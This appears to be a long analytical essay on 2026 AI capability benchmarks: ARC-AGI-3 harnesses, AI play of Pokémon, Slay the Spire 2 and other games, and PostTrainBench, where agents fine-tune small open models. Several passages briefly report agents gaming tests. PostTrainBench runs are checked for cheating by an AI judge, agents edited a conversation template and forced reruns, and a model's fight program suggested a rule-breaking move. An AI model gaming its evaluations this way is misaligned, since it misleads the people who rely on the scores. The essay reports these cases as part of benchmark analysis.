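OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, so the model doesn't have to work out the game from scratch each time. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

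The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. Because the games differ, the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. He ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he did not object to general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that comparisons between companies become less even when each uses its own settings, but thought this was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

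The foundation now publishes scores from both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits it did the same, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Standard scores are also the ones to use for a trend over the year.

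The Provider Adapter score may still be the better guide to how fast a model can learn. Human testers remembered their thoughts between moves, and a company that deploys an agent will normally let it do the same. The Standard harness partly tests whether a model writes good notes to itself. The foundation defends this by arguing that a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning effort set to low but 35.2% with reasoning turned off, an odd result that suggests how much the notes matter. With no private reasoning, the model may have done more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning off.

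### How successful agents play

The two best programs in a small preview competition in 2025 relied on search, exploring as much as they could in the hope of finding a winning sequence of moves. Tufa Labs' entry, which won with 12.58%, trained a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, so that it could avoid the others. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the game states it had visited and the moves that connected them.

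Early language models had a different problem, which was forming the wrong idea of a game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the errors the foundation found when it reviewed play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Sometimes a model saw what one action did but never worked out the general rule. Sometimes it treated the game as a familiar one and applied the wrong rules. A model could also finish an early level without learning the rule that later levels needed, and that success could make things worse by seeming to confirm a mistaken theory.

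One remedy is to have the agent write its theory of the game as a program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) calls such a program an executable world model, and stresses that the agent keeps it and revises it throughout the game. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that works this way:

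1. The agent writes a Python program that predicts how the game will respond to each action.
2. Checking software compares the program's predictions with everything that has happened so far. If they disagree, the agent has to correct the program.
3. The agent rewrites the program to make it simpler.
4. It uses the program to plan a sequence of actions, and then plays the sequence in the real game.

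EfficientZero modeled each game with a neural network trained on two hours of play. A model written as a program can encode a rule such as "walls block movement" after a few observations and apply it everywhere on the grid.

Checking a program against past moves helps with the first kind of mistake, because a rule that fits only one situation will soon make a wrong prediction. But a program may reproduce every move so far and still be wrong about a button nobody has pressed. Simplifying the program reduces this risk. When several programs fit the same observations, one with a few general rules is more likely to hold in a new situation than one with a long list of special cases.

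With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. Rodionov used the same agent and prompts for every game, with no game-specific hints. GPT-5.5's official score was 0.43%, but that was on harder games, so the gap between it and 58.12% overstates what the agent added. Only the model changed between Rodionov's two runs, so they show that a better model helps but not how much of the score comes from checking, simplifying or planning.

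Other harnesses help a model look up what it has already seen and done. Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 search a full record of its observations and actions by running code. Their harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, tr87, but left it at 0% on a version of another, bp35. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids well enough, and that harnesses built around known games don't carry over to new ones. The second conclusion seems too strong, because the foundation names three games that researchers used to build the harnesses, and tr87 isn't among them. The Duke harness may have carried over to some new games and failed on others. Faisal reports that Fox and colleagues later won the competition's prize for best paper with a similar approach.

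Astra did much of this without a special harness. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it in its notes to record where objects were, what each control did, and which steps to take next. One note from a game with extending arms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July. When ARC Prize also gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote separate programs for the maze, combat and patrols in tu93, and another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize had predicted in its paper that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own systems, as happened earlier with prompting models to reason step by step.

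### Whether the scores show faster learning

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calls this a step change in both how efficiently a model learns new environments and how well it solves them.

The harness results support him in one respect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had already had the skills they needed before playing, removing their memory of earlier turns should not have hurt them much. Some of the gain must come from not losing track of a plan, but such a large gain is hard to explain unless the model was also using what it had learned during the game.

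Using fewer actions than people is weaker evidence of efficient learning than it seems, because people had little reason to save actions. They were paid for each game they solved in a limited time, and pressing a key to see what happens is quicker than thinking it through. A model can write pages of reasoning before each move without lowering its score. Nobody tells the models how the scoring works either, but they may reason at length by default. The action count also includes both exploring and carrying out a plan, so a model could beat the human baseline by planning shorter routes even if it needed just as many moves to discover the rules.

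Deliberation made Astra's 99.9% run expensive, at about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, before bonuses. ARC Prize replies that most benchmarks already measure computing cost, and that counting actions shows how much experience a player needed. Action counts are useful to a forecaster worried about jobs where mistakes are expensive and computation is cheap, but they don't show whether AI will be cheaper than people.

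The effect of pre-training is harder to exclude. The games leave out words and familiar objects, but a model trained on text about thousands of video games will have learned that games tend to have walls, goals and limited lives. The human testers knew this too, so comparing models with them is fairer than it would be for a game with published guides.

A more serious worry is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format was public. The company could have paid people to label good and bad moves in similar puzzles, or rewarded the model for exploring and correcting itself in them. There is no direct evidence that it did, and Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

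Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, provides indirect evidence. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with two other models. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though he can't tell from his test what Anthropic trained on.

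The foundation attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning, and it made the semi-private games unlike the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less. But this mainly protects against training on the public games themselves. A company could generate thousands of new games with many different mechanics and train on those. The foundation lists this as a form of overfitting, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The competition shows that a system built for this one benchmark can score highly. Tufa Labs' system, which can run without an internet connection, scored 72.56% on held-back games. That is higher than Astra's Standard score in September, although the two sets of games differ. Because companies could prepare for the benchmark in these ways, a high score has a lower likelihood ratio.

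A model that learns these games quickly may not learn other things quickly. ARC Prize notes that the games are predictable and have fixed goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player also knows for certain that it has succeeded when it finishes a level, while a new employee rarely gets such clear feedback.

The foundation can cite its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, in favour of a wider reading. Models that had only been made larger did poorly on it for years. OpenAI's first reasoning models then did well on it in late 2024, before coding agents based on similar methods came into wide use. This is a success for the series, but it is one case, and the foundation chose it. In its March paper, the foundation also argued that reasoning models do well only where they already know a subject and can get exact feedback. Astra's results are evidence against the first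 condition, since the games were new to it, but not against the second. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal says it will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas.

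## Forecasts about Pokémon and Slay the Spire

The ARC-AGI-3 games are small and predictable, and people usually finish or give up within minutes. For two of her 2026 forecasts, Ajeya Cotra chose Pokémon and Slay the Spire 2, commercial games that take dozens of hours to finish or master. She uses games to test in-context learning, and in Planned Obsolescence (2026) she specifies several hours of play with a harness not built for that game.

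### The two forecasts and their conditions

In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. She gave it about a 20% chance of matching a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2, which was two months from release. She set these odds for groups of tasks rather than for each game, expecting AI to manage four of five easier tasks and one of five harder ones.

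She also set conditions that rule out most ways of succeeding without learning during play. Both forecasts exclude fine-tuning on the game, because a program in training can practise for far longer than any person. AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* reports that AlphaDefect, a system trained specifically for Slay the Spire 2, wins about 80% of its runs at a very hard setting after 14.2 billion decisions. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, put a winning run at that setting at several hundred decisions, so AlphaDefect's practice amounts to tens of millions of runs, compared with perhaps fifty for a person who plays for 50 hours.

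The harness has to be generic, because a harness made for one game can contain what its designers learned about that game. For Pokémon, Cotra allowed no more help than the harness provides in Claude Plays Pokémon, Anthropic's long-running livestream. In September, Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of options, finished Pokémon Red in under a week, but much of the learning happened in the harness. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Claude Opus 5 read the game log and rewrote the options whenever Jev got stuck, and viewers sent in tips. The developer's list of changes to the harness had 474 entries, most of which described a failure and its fix. Another developer at first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the starting town.

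For Slay the Spire 2, Planned Obsolescence adds that the model must not have trained on guides to the game. If it has, the test uses a similarly complicated game released later. Cotra picked the sequel because there is probably much more to memorize about the original. She set no condition about guides for Pokémon, although people have been writing guides to Pokémon Red for nearly thirty years.

She didn't set a budget for either game. Where cost mattered, she imagined the AI spending about as much as it would cost to hire a person for the same task.

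### Claude finishes Pokémon

David Hershey of Anthropic began Claude Plays Pokémon in 2024 to see how the model handles very long tasks. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* says it was at first a big deal when Claude left the player's house and found Professor Oak, which happens in the opening minutes of the game. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further but sometimes spent days in Viridian Forest, an early maze. It could act on a wrong guess for hours before dropping it. Hershey considered this progress, because earlier models never dropped their wrong guesses.

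Claude Opus 4.5 hadn't finished Pokémon Red by January 2026, when Cotra made her forecast. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish it, after about 112,000 steps and several months of play. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, in about 50 hours. Cotra thought a typical ten-year-old would need a similar amount of time, and in August she counted the forecast as met.

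All these models had very probably trained on Pokémon walkthroughs, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still got lost in the forest. Walkthroughs alone therefore don't explain why the newer models finished. Fable 5 may have read the screen better, kept better notes or abandoned bad guesses sooner. Anthropic may also have trained it on other games. Any of these would make it better at playing over long stretches, which is the ability Hershey wanted to measure.

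The evidence about learning speed is weaker, because a single completed run doesn't show whether the player improved between hour 5 and hour 40.

### Comparing a child's brain with a model

Cotra also made a stronger claim, that Claude seems significantly more efficient than the child at learning the game. Her reason is that the child has a much bigger brain. She thinks the fairest comparison is how much computation each of them uses to reach the same performance, and she estimates 10¹⁵ operations per second for the child and perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ per token for a leading model. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Fifty hours of the child's play then comes to

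$$50 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} = 1.8 \times 10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

and a model would match that after

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{20}}{4 \times 10^{11}} = 4.5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{tokens}$$

So a model that finishes the game on fewer than 450 million tokens has used less computation than the child. To use that many in 50 hours, it would have to process 2,500 tokens a second. If it wrote 100 tokens a second for all 50 hours and we counted only those tokens, it would use 18 million, or 4% of the 450 million.

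But a model also has to read, and the computation this takes depends heavily on the harness. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation before each move. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that the prompt of one such Slay the Spire 2 agent grew to about 500,000 tokens. At that length, 900 moves would use up the child's entire budget if the model reprocessed the whole prompt each time. In practice, companies store and reuse most of the earlier processing, which avoids most of the computation. Cotra's claim is plausible but unproven without a count of the tokens that Fable 5 processed.

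The result depends just as much on the estimate of the brain's computing power, and published estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, the model could use only 4.5 million tokens, or 25 per second, and the child would probably win.

The sum also leaves out everything that happened before the game began. By Cotra's figure, a ten-year-old's brain has already performed about 3 × 10²³ operations. Training a model takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running it, so pre-training would pass the child's lifetime total after about 260 billion tokens, and leading models train on trillions. If we count childhood and pre-training, the child is the more efficient learner. However, a company deciding whether to run one more copy of a finished model can ignore pre-training, because that computation is already done.

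Cotra's comparison is of computation, but Atari researchers measured sample efficiency in hours of play, and by that measure Fable 5 and the child are about even. Perhaps the child's brain does more computation per minute of play, and the model makes up for it with what it has read. The comparison helps estimate what AI labour will cost, but it doesn't show that the model learned more from each hour.

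### Slay the Spire 2

Slay the Spire 2 has eleven difficulty settings, from Ascension 0 to Ascension 10. In August, Cotra judged that AI had not yet met her forecast for the game. Her main evidence was AgenticSTS, Cheng and colleagues' agent. Before each decision, its harness assembles a new prompt from stored parts, such as the legal moves, the relevant game rules, summaries of past runs and short strategy guides. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent won 3 of 10 runs at Ascension 0 without the guides or summaries, and 6 of 10 with the guides. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

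Six wins out of ten is much better than ordinary play. Mega Crit, the game's developer, reports that players won 16% of 240 million runs at this setting. But Cotra had asked for a top player's win rate, and she cites a record of 0 wins in 21 runs at Ascension 2. The harness was also highly specialized. Cheng and colleagues tried the same Gemini model with two harnesses built by other people, and it won none of its five runs with either.

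In the Ascension 0 test, the agent's memory was frozen, so it couldn't learn from one run to the next. A separate experiment comes closer to what Cotra wants to measure. The agent moved up a setting after each win and retried after each loss. When it could save lessons after every run, the highest setting it attempted was Ascension 6 to 8, compared with Ascension 2 to 4 when it couldn't. This is some evidence of learning, although the highest setting attempted is a rough measure. The result also seems inconsistent with Cotra's figure of 0 wins in 21 runs, because the agent would normally have to win at Ascension 2 before trying Ascension 3. That figure probably covers only some versions of the agent.

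Newer results are much better. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarizes the researcher's reports, gives results from SpireClimb, an October benchmark that covers both Slay the Spire games. Leading models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, they could barely win at all. The table compares these results with those of other players.

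| Player | Ascension 0 | Ascension 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All human players | 16% | |
| AgenticSTS with strategy guides | 6 of 10 | |
| Chen and Xie's trained networks | 80.2% | 8.05% |
| Leading general models (either game) | over 90% | up to 20% |
| AlphaDefect | | about 80% |

The general models may therefore have overtaken Chen and Xie's networks, which trained only on this game. Those networks are tiny, with 6.6 million parameters, and choose each move without looking ahead. AlphaDefect, which does look ahead, still performs far better.

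Whether 20% satisfies Cotra's forecast depends on which version we use. In January, she compared the AI with a top player and gave it "some time" to learn. In August, she described the human as a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, and gave the AI a comparable amount of practice. *AlphaDefect* (2026) calls its system expert-level in its title, and if top players also win around 80% of their runs at Ascension 10, the general models are far below the January standard. The August standard could be much lower. AUTOMATON explains that each character has to win at one setting to unlock the next, so a newcomer with time for about fifty runs would spend many of them reaching Ascension 10. Even a very talented newcomer might win only 20% of the rest.

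The condition on guides is also getting harder to meet. By October the game had been out for seven months, and the newest models may have trained on advice about it. Under Cotra's January rule, a fair test of those models would need a newer game.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated progress at the easiest setting, Ascension 0. In May, the Manifold prediction market *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2* gave a 42% chance that a language-model agent would do this by the end of 2027. The agent has to win three Ascension 0 runs in a row, and the market's creator wants its chance of doing so to be above 75%, which requires a win rate of about 91% per run. If Epoch AI's figure of over 90% holds for the sequel, models were near or above that rate more than a year before the deadline.

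### Improving with practice

Epoch AI tests directly for learning by having a model play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. In July, leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans. For comparison, Epoch AI paid 15 people $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, to learn the game for up to 60 hours each.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the researchers then banned. The perfect scores don't show whether the model discovered the card through play, which would be a good example of learning, or noticed its strength by reading carefully before the first game.

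Practice is also expensive. A single evening of play for *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* cost $100 when the game came out, so 50 hours could easily have cost over $1,000. That may be one reason most tests measure how well an agent plays and few measure how much it improves.

Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any other AI system had in a 141-hour Minecraft test run by the testing company Vals AI. Astra wrote down lessons from its mistakes, including a reminder that a tall green shape it had taken for a creeper, an exploding monster, was only sugarcane. Then a real creeper destroyed the chest holding its best equipment and the bed that marked its restart point, and Astra spent the next several hours doing little except farming potatoes. It could correct small errors, but it had trouble making a new plan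 after losing nearly everything.

### Learning a shooter in an hour

Cotra had been thinking about games as a test of learning for some years. In the 2023 *AI Timelines* dialogue, she proposed a hypothetical AI that becomes decent at its first shooter game after about an hour. Ege Erdil said that seeing such an AI in 2025 would probably change his view substantially.

DeepMind's SIMA, an early candidate, trained on several three-dimensional games and then did almost as well in a new one as an agent trained on that game. But the test covered only basic tasks that took ten seconds at most, which are much simpler than learning to play a shooter. At the end of 2025, the leading Claude model was still stuck partway through Pokémon Red.

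Some results from 2026 come closer. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes a YouTube video in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra fought each other in Mortal Kombat II. After two practice games, each model could study the recordings for as long as it liked. Astra studied for about 20 minutes and Claude for about twice as long. Claude found, among other things, that one of its punches only worked after seven frames of plain crouching, and it then won all six games. Claude learned a specific and useful fact quickly, but the conditions were favorable. The game paused five times a second to let the models think, and each model had written a program to describe the fight and press the buttons. At one point Claude's program also suggested a combination of moves, which broke the rules, and the organizer restarted the finals.

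Neither Astra's run through Portal in September nor the ARC-AGI-3 results fit Cotra's description. Portal is played in first person, but it is a puzzle game, and Tom's Hardware notes that the model received the player's position along with screenshots. The ARC-AGI-3 results show quick learning in games that were new to the models, but those games never require a player to aim at a moving target. Today's leading models have also read about shooters in training, so a shooter would not be a wholly unfamiliar kind of game to any of them. Erdil's test would now need a new game with unusual rules, played at full speed, with scores recorded throughout the hour.

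### Forecasts for other games

The Metaculus forecasts for similar milestones are somewhat old. In November 2025, 18 people on Metaculus gave a median date of May 2029 for an AI agent winning Portal 2 on its first run, with a range from April 2027 to October 2032. Ten months later, Astra finished the first Portal. Portal 2 is longer, and the forecasters may have pictured an agent playing without pauses. May 2029 looks late if the question allows pauses and position data.

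Forty people made predictions about VideoGameBench, a benchmark in which models play commercial games from the 1990s. They expected the best average score on a selection of its games to be 48.5% at the start of 2028, but they were very unsure, with a range of 23.5% to 80.4%. The harness could again determine the result. In September, an Astra-based program repeatedly beat what many consider the hardest setting in Balatro, a card game loosely based on poker. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* explains that Python tools did the calculations and another program checked which moves were legal, leaving the strategy to Astra.

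The latest median forecast, July 2036, was for The Talos Principle, a first-person puzzle game in which the AI would have to reach the main ending without being told that this was the goal. Only seven people gave forecasts, and they did so before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3. Astra now works out unstated goals in nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game, though those games are far shorter and have only one way to win.

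## PostTrainBench: AI agents fine-tuning open models

Forecasters assessing the claim that AI already speeds up AI research can watch for an agent that scores above 51.1% on PostTrainBench. That is the average score of the official instruct models, the assistant versions of four small open models, which the models' own developers trained and released. An agent that passed it would have beaten those developers on average while working alone for ten hours at a time. After the first results, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his newsletter, that agents can do this work, "but not as well as humans".

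### The task and the rules

An agent works on one small model and one test at a time. The models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, where the figure before the B is the approximate number of weights in billions. Two of the seven tests cover mathematics, with hard competition problems in AIME 2025 and school arithmetic in GSM8K. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval has short Python programming tasks. In BFCL, the model reads a request and a description of a software function, then has to write a call to that function with exactly the right values. The other two tests, Arena-Hard for creative writing and HealthBench for health advice, are open-ended, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grades the answers.

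PostTrainBench pairs each of four models with each of seven tests, for a total of 28 tasks. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on every task, or 84 runs per agent, and ran most of the other agents once on each.

The agent's instructions are to make the model as good as possible at the named test and never to ask the user for feedback. The agent can use any training method and almost any data. It may not train on the test's questions or answers, change the evaluation script, or start from any model except the one it was given. It can run the evaluation script any number of times, so it can measure its progress on the real test.

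Another AI agent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, then checks the run's code for cheating. If it finds any, the run gets the untrained model's score, so an agent whose honest attempts have all failed loses no points by cheating.

In the run that raised Gemma from 0% to 37.3% on HumanEval, Claude Opus 4.5 used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make good answers to example questions more likely. To save memory, it used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. To keep HumanEval's problems out of the training data, Opus 4.5 discarded any example that defined a function with one of more than 70 names used in the test. This filter would miss a copied problem whose function had been renamed.

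Gemma's improvement probably came from more than learning the test's format. When Rank and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, the untrained Gemma solved only 0.5% of the HumanEval problems. Google's own assistant version of Gemma solves 69.5%, according to *TrainExplorer*. The agent got a little over halfway to that score with one GPU in less than a day.

### How the score works

A plain average over the seven tests would depend mostly on the tests where post-training makes the biggest difference. Rank and colleagues correct for this by giving each test a weight equal to one divided by the gap between the official and untrained models:

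$$w_i = \frac{1}{\text{official score}_i - \text{untrained score}_i}$$

PostTrainBench then divides each raw weight by the sum of all seven, so that the weights add up to 1. On BFCL, the official models average 85.0% and the untrained ones 1.5%, a gap of 83.5 points, so the raw weight is 1/83.5, or 0.0120. On AIME the gap is only 27.5 points, so the raw weight is 0.0364. The seven raw weights sum to 0.1606, which gives BFCL a final weight of 0.075 and AIME one of 0.226.

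As a result, closing the whole gap on any test adds the same amount to the overall score. On BFCL it adds 83.5 × 0.075, or about 6.2 points, and on AIME it adds 27.5 × 0.226, also about 6.2. The overall score is therefore another way to express the average share of the gap an agent closes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original paper, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. It gained 15.7 of a possible 43.6 points, so it closed 36% of the gap.

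The table breaks that gain down by test. The last column is the improvement multiplied by the weight. It adds up to 15.6 because of rounding.

| Test | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | Official | Weight | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 0.2265 | 0.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 0.0904 | 0.6 |
| BFCL | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 0.0746 | 5.6 |
| GPQA | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 0.2246 | 3.8 |
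| GSM8K | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 0.0936 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 0.1841 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 0.1061 | 1.3 |

Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, describes the average as a measure of broad post-training competence. This overstates how broad Opus 4.6's gain is, because more than a third of it comes from BFCL alone.

The GPQA gain may not reflect any improvement in scientific ability. Random guessing would score 25%, and the untrained models score below that because they often fail to give an answer in the required form. Teaching a model only to pick an answer at random and state it properly would raise the overall score by 3.7 points, close to the 3.8 points that Opus 4.6 gained from GPQA. Its gain on AIME amounts to about one extra problem out of 30.

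Rank and colleagues expected agents to raise scores from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Supervised fine-tuning is enough to teach both.

### Examples in the prompt

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises the untrained models' average from 7.5% to 18.1%. This is the kind of in-context learning that did not impress Cotra. The gain is about two-thirds as large as the one Opus 4.6 achieved by training.

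Opus 4.6's remaining lead of 5.1 points comes entirely from BFCL, where examples in the prompt barely helped. On the other six tests combined, the models it trained did slightly worse than untrained models with examples. The trained models scored higher on GPQA (25.5% vs. 22.6%) but lower on GSM8K (41.0% vs. 45.0%) and HumanEval (24.7% vs. 31.5%).

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the trained models usually had to answer without examples. A model that needs no examples is also more convenient to use. But if an agent uses up to ten hours of GPU time and improves the model only about as much as a longer prompt would have, it hasn't done much research.

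### The record so far

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5, from November, scored 17.1%, and Opus 4.6 reached the top of the leaderboard in February 2026 with 23.2%. Rank and colleagues concluded from this rise that the gap to the official models might close faster than expected.

Part of the rise comes from comparing models of different sizes. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, and at any given time it does much better on this benchmark than Sonnet. Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.4%, 6.5 points more than Sonnet 4.5 and about half the 13.3-point gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released between the two Opus models, had scored 21.4%, so Opus 4.6 raised the record by less than two points. Repeat evaluations of the same agent typically differ by about that much.

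The leaderboard changed several times in the spring. In early March, Rank and colleagues reran some of the tests because agents had edited the template that formats conversations for the small model. Later that month they added a version of Opus 4.6 that can process more text at once, and in April Opus 4.7 took first place. The paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent, which is still within the range Rank and colleagues had expected to be easy.

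Results from *TrainExplorer*, in November, are well above it. Its researchers ran two newer general-purpose agents on individual base models, including SmolLM3:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| BFCL | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| GPQA | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
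| HealthBench | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| HumanEval | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The untrained SmolLM3 averages 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap. It can't have done this through formatting alone, since it came close to the official model on arithmetic and solved more than half of the programming problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Opus 4.8 on most tests with exact answers, but worse on the two that another model grades. Taking the better agent's score on each test gives an average of 39.9%, about five points below the official model.

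SmolLM3 is an easier target than the full set of models. Its official version scores 44.8%, and Gemma's scores 46.6%. The official versions of all four models average 51.1%, so the two Qwen models must average about 56%. An agent could therefore match the official scores on SmolLM3 and Gemma and still fall short of 51.1% overall.

An aggregator site lists full scores of 44.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 49.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, but both are unconfirmed. OpenAI published results on dozens of benchmarks when it launched Astra, but not on PostTrainBench.

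Clark predicted in August that an agent would pass 51.1% before the end of 2026. The early results pointed to a slightly later date. Rank and colleagues describe the rise from 9.9% to 23.2% as taking roughly six months, and at that pace an agent would reach 51.1% around March 2027. Extrapolating from the gain between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gives about April. If the unconfirmed 49.3% is right, progress has been considerably faster than either projection, and the record is only 1.8 points below 51.1%. With a gap that small, an agent could pass the official score through a lucky set of runs.

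### How the agents train

Rank and colleagues let agents choose any training method, and all the agents chose supervised fine-tuning. They worked mainly on the data and the settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for each task, and sometimes more. Much everyday engineering is done this way, but it involves few decisions about which approach to take.

Only Anthropic's agents tried reinforcement learning, in which the small model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks, always after a round of supervised fine-tuning, and Opus 4.6 used it in 3%.

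The results don't show an obvious benefit from reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 used it on AIME, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval. Sonnet 4.6 had the best HumanEval score of any agent in the paper, 42.4%, but did worse than Opus 4.6 on the other three. On GSM8K its models averaged 25.7%, only about five points above the untrained ones. But Sonnet 4.6 went through the tasks only once, and it differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways.

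This method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, and the untrained models solve just 1.7% of AIME problems. If a model tries each problem eight times at that rate, it will fail every attempt on about 87% of them, leaving the training program nothing to reinforce on those problems. An agent can start with easier problems, but it then has to find or make a suitable series of them and still leave time for training. Rank and colleagues thought getting close to 50% would probably require reinforcement learning, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) or a new method.

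Many agents also stop long before their time is up. GPT-5.3 Codex took 53 minutes per task at its medium reasoning setting and scored 13.8%. At the high setting it took an hour and 39 minutes and scored 17.8%. Opus 4.5 used more of its time but stopped improving after about five hours. Rank and colleagues also tried giving agents 20 hours, but dropped the experiment because agents often finished in less than ten.

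For some later leaderboard entries, a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. A simple program could have done the same, so this hardly counts as human help with the research, but it makes these entries hard to compare with the others.

### What a better harness adds

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in the company's own harness, Codex CLI, and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. That difference is larger than the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both Anthropic's harness and OpenCode, so the choice of harness matters much more for some models than for others. A good harness also doesn't make a weak agent perform well. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in Anthropic's harness, slightly below the untrained models, and many of its runs ended without a usable model.

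Other researchers have built harnesses specifically for post-training. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience into reusable instructions for planning and record-keeping, data preparation, training, and evaluation. Agents with these instructions consistently beat agents with only a command line. Each of the four parts contributed to the improvement, which suggests that agents had been losing points throughout the process rather than at one step.

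A harness called ANDES seems to have greatly improved the score of GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, a page that collects published results, lists an increase from 20% to 31.9%. The page labels ANDES a proposed method, so the figures presumably come from its developers. They probably cover only one base model, because the page gives the official score as 44.81%, exactly the figure for SmolLM3 in *TrainExplorer*. In Rank and colleagues' full evaluation with OpenCode, GLM-4.7 scored 7.5%, the same as the untrained models.

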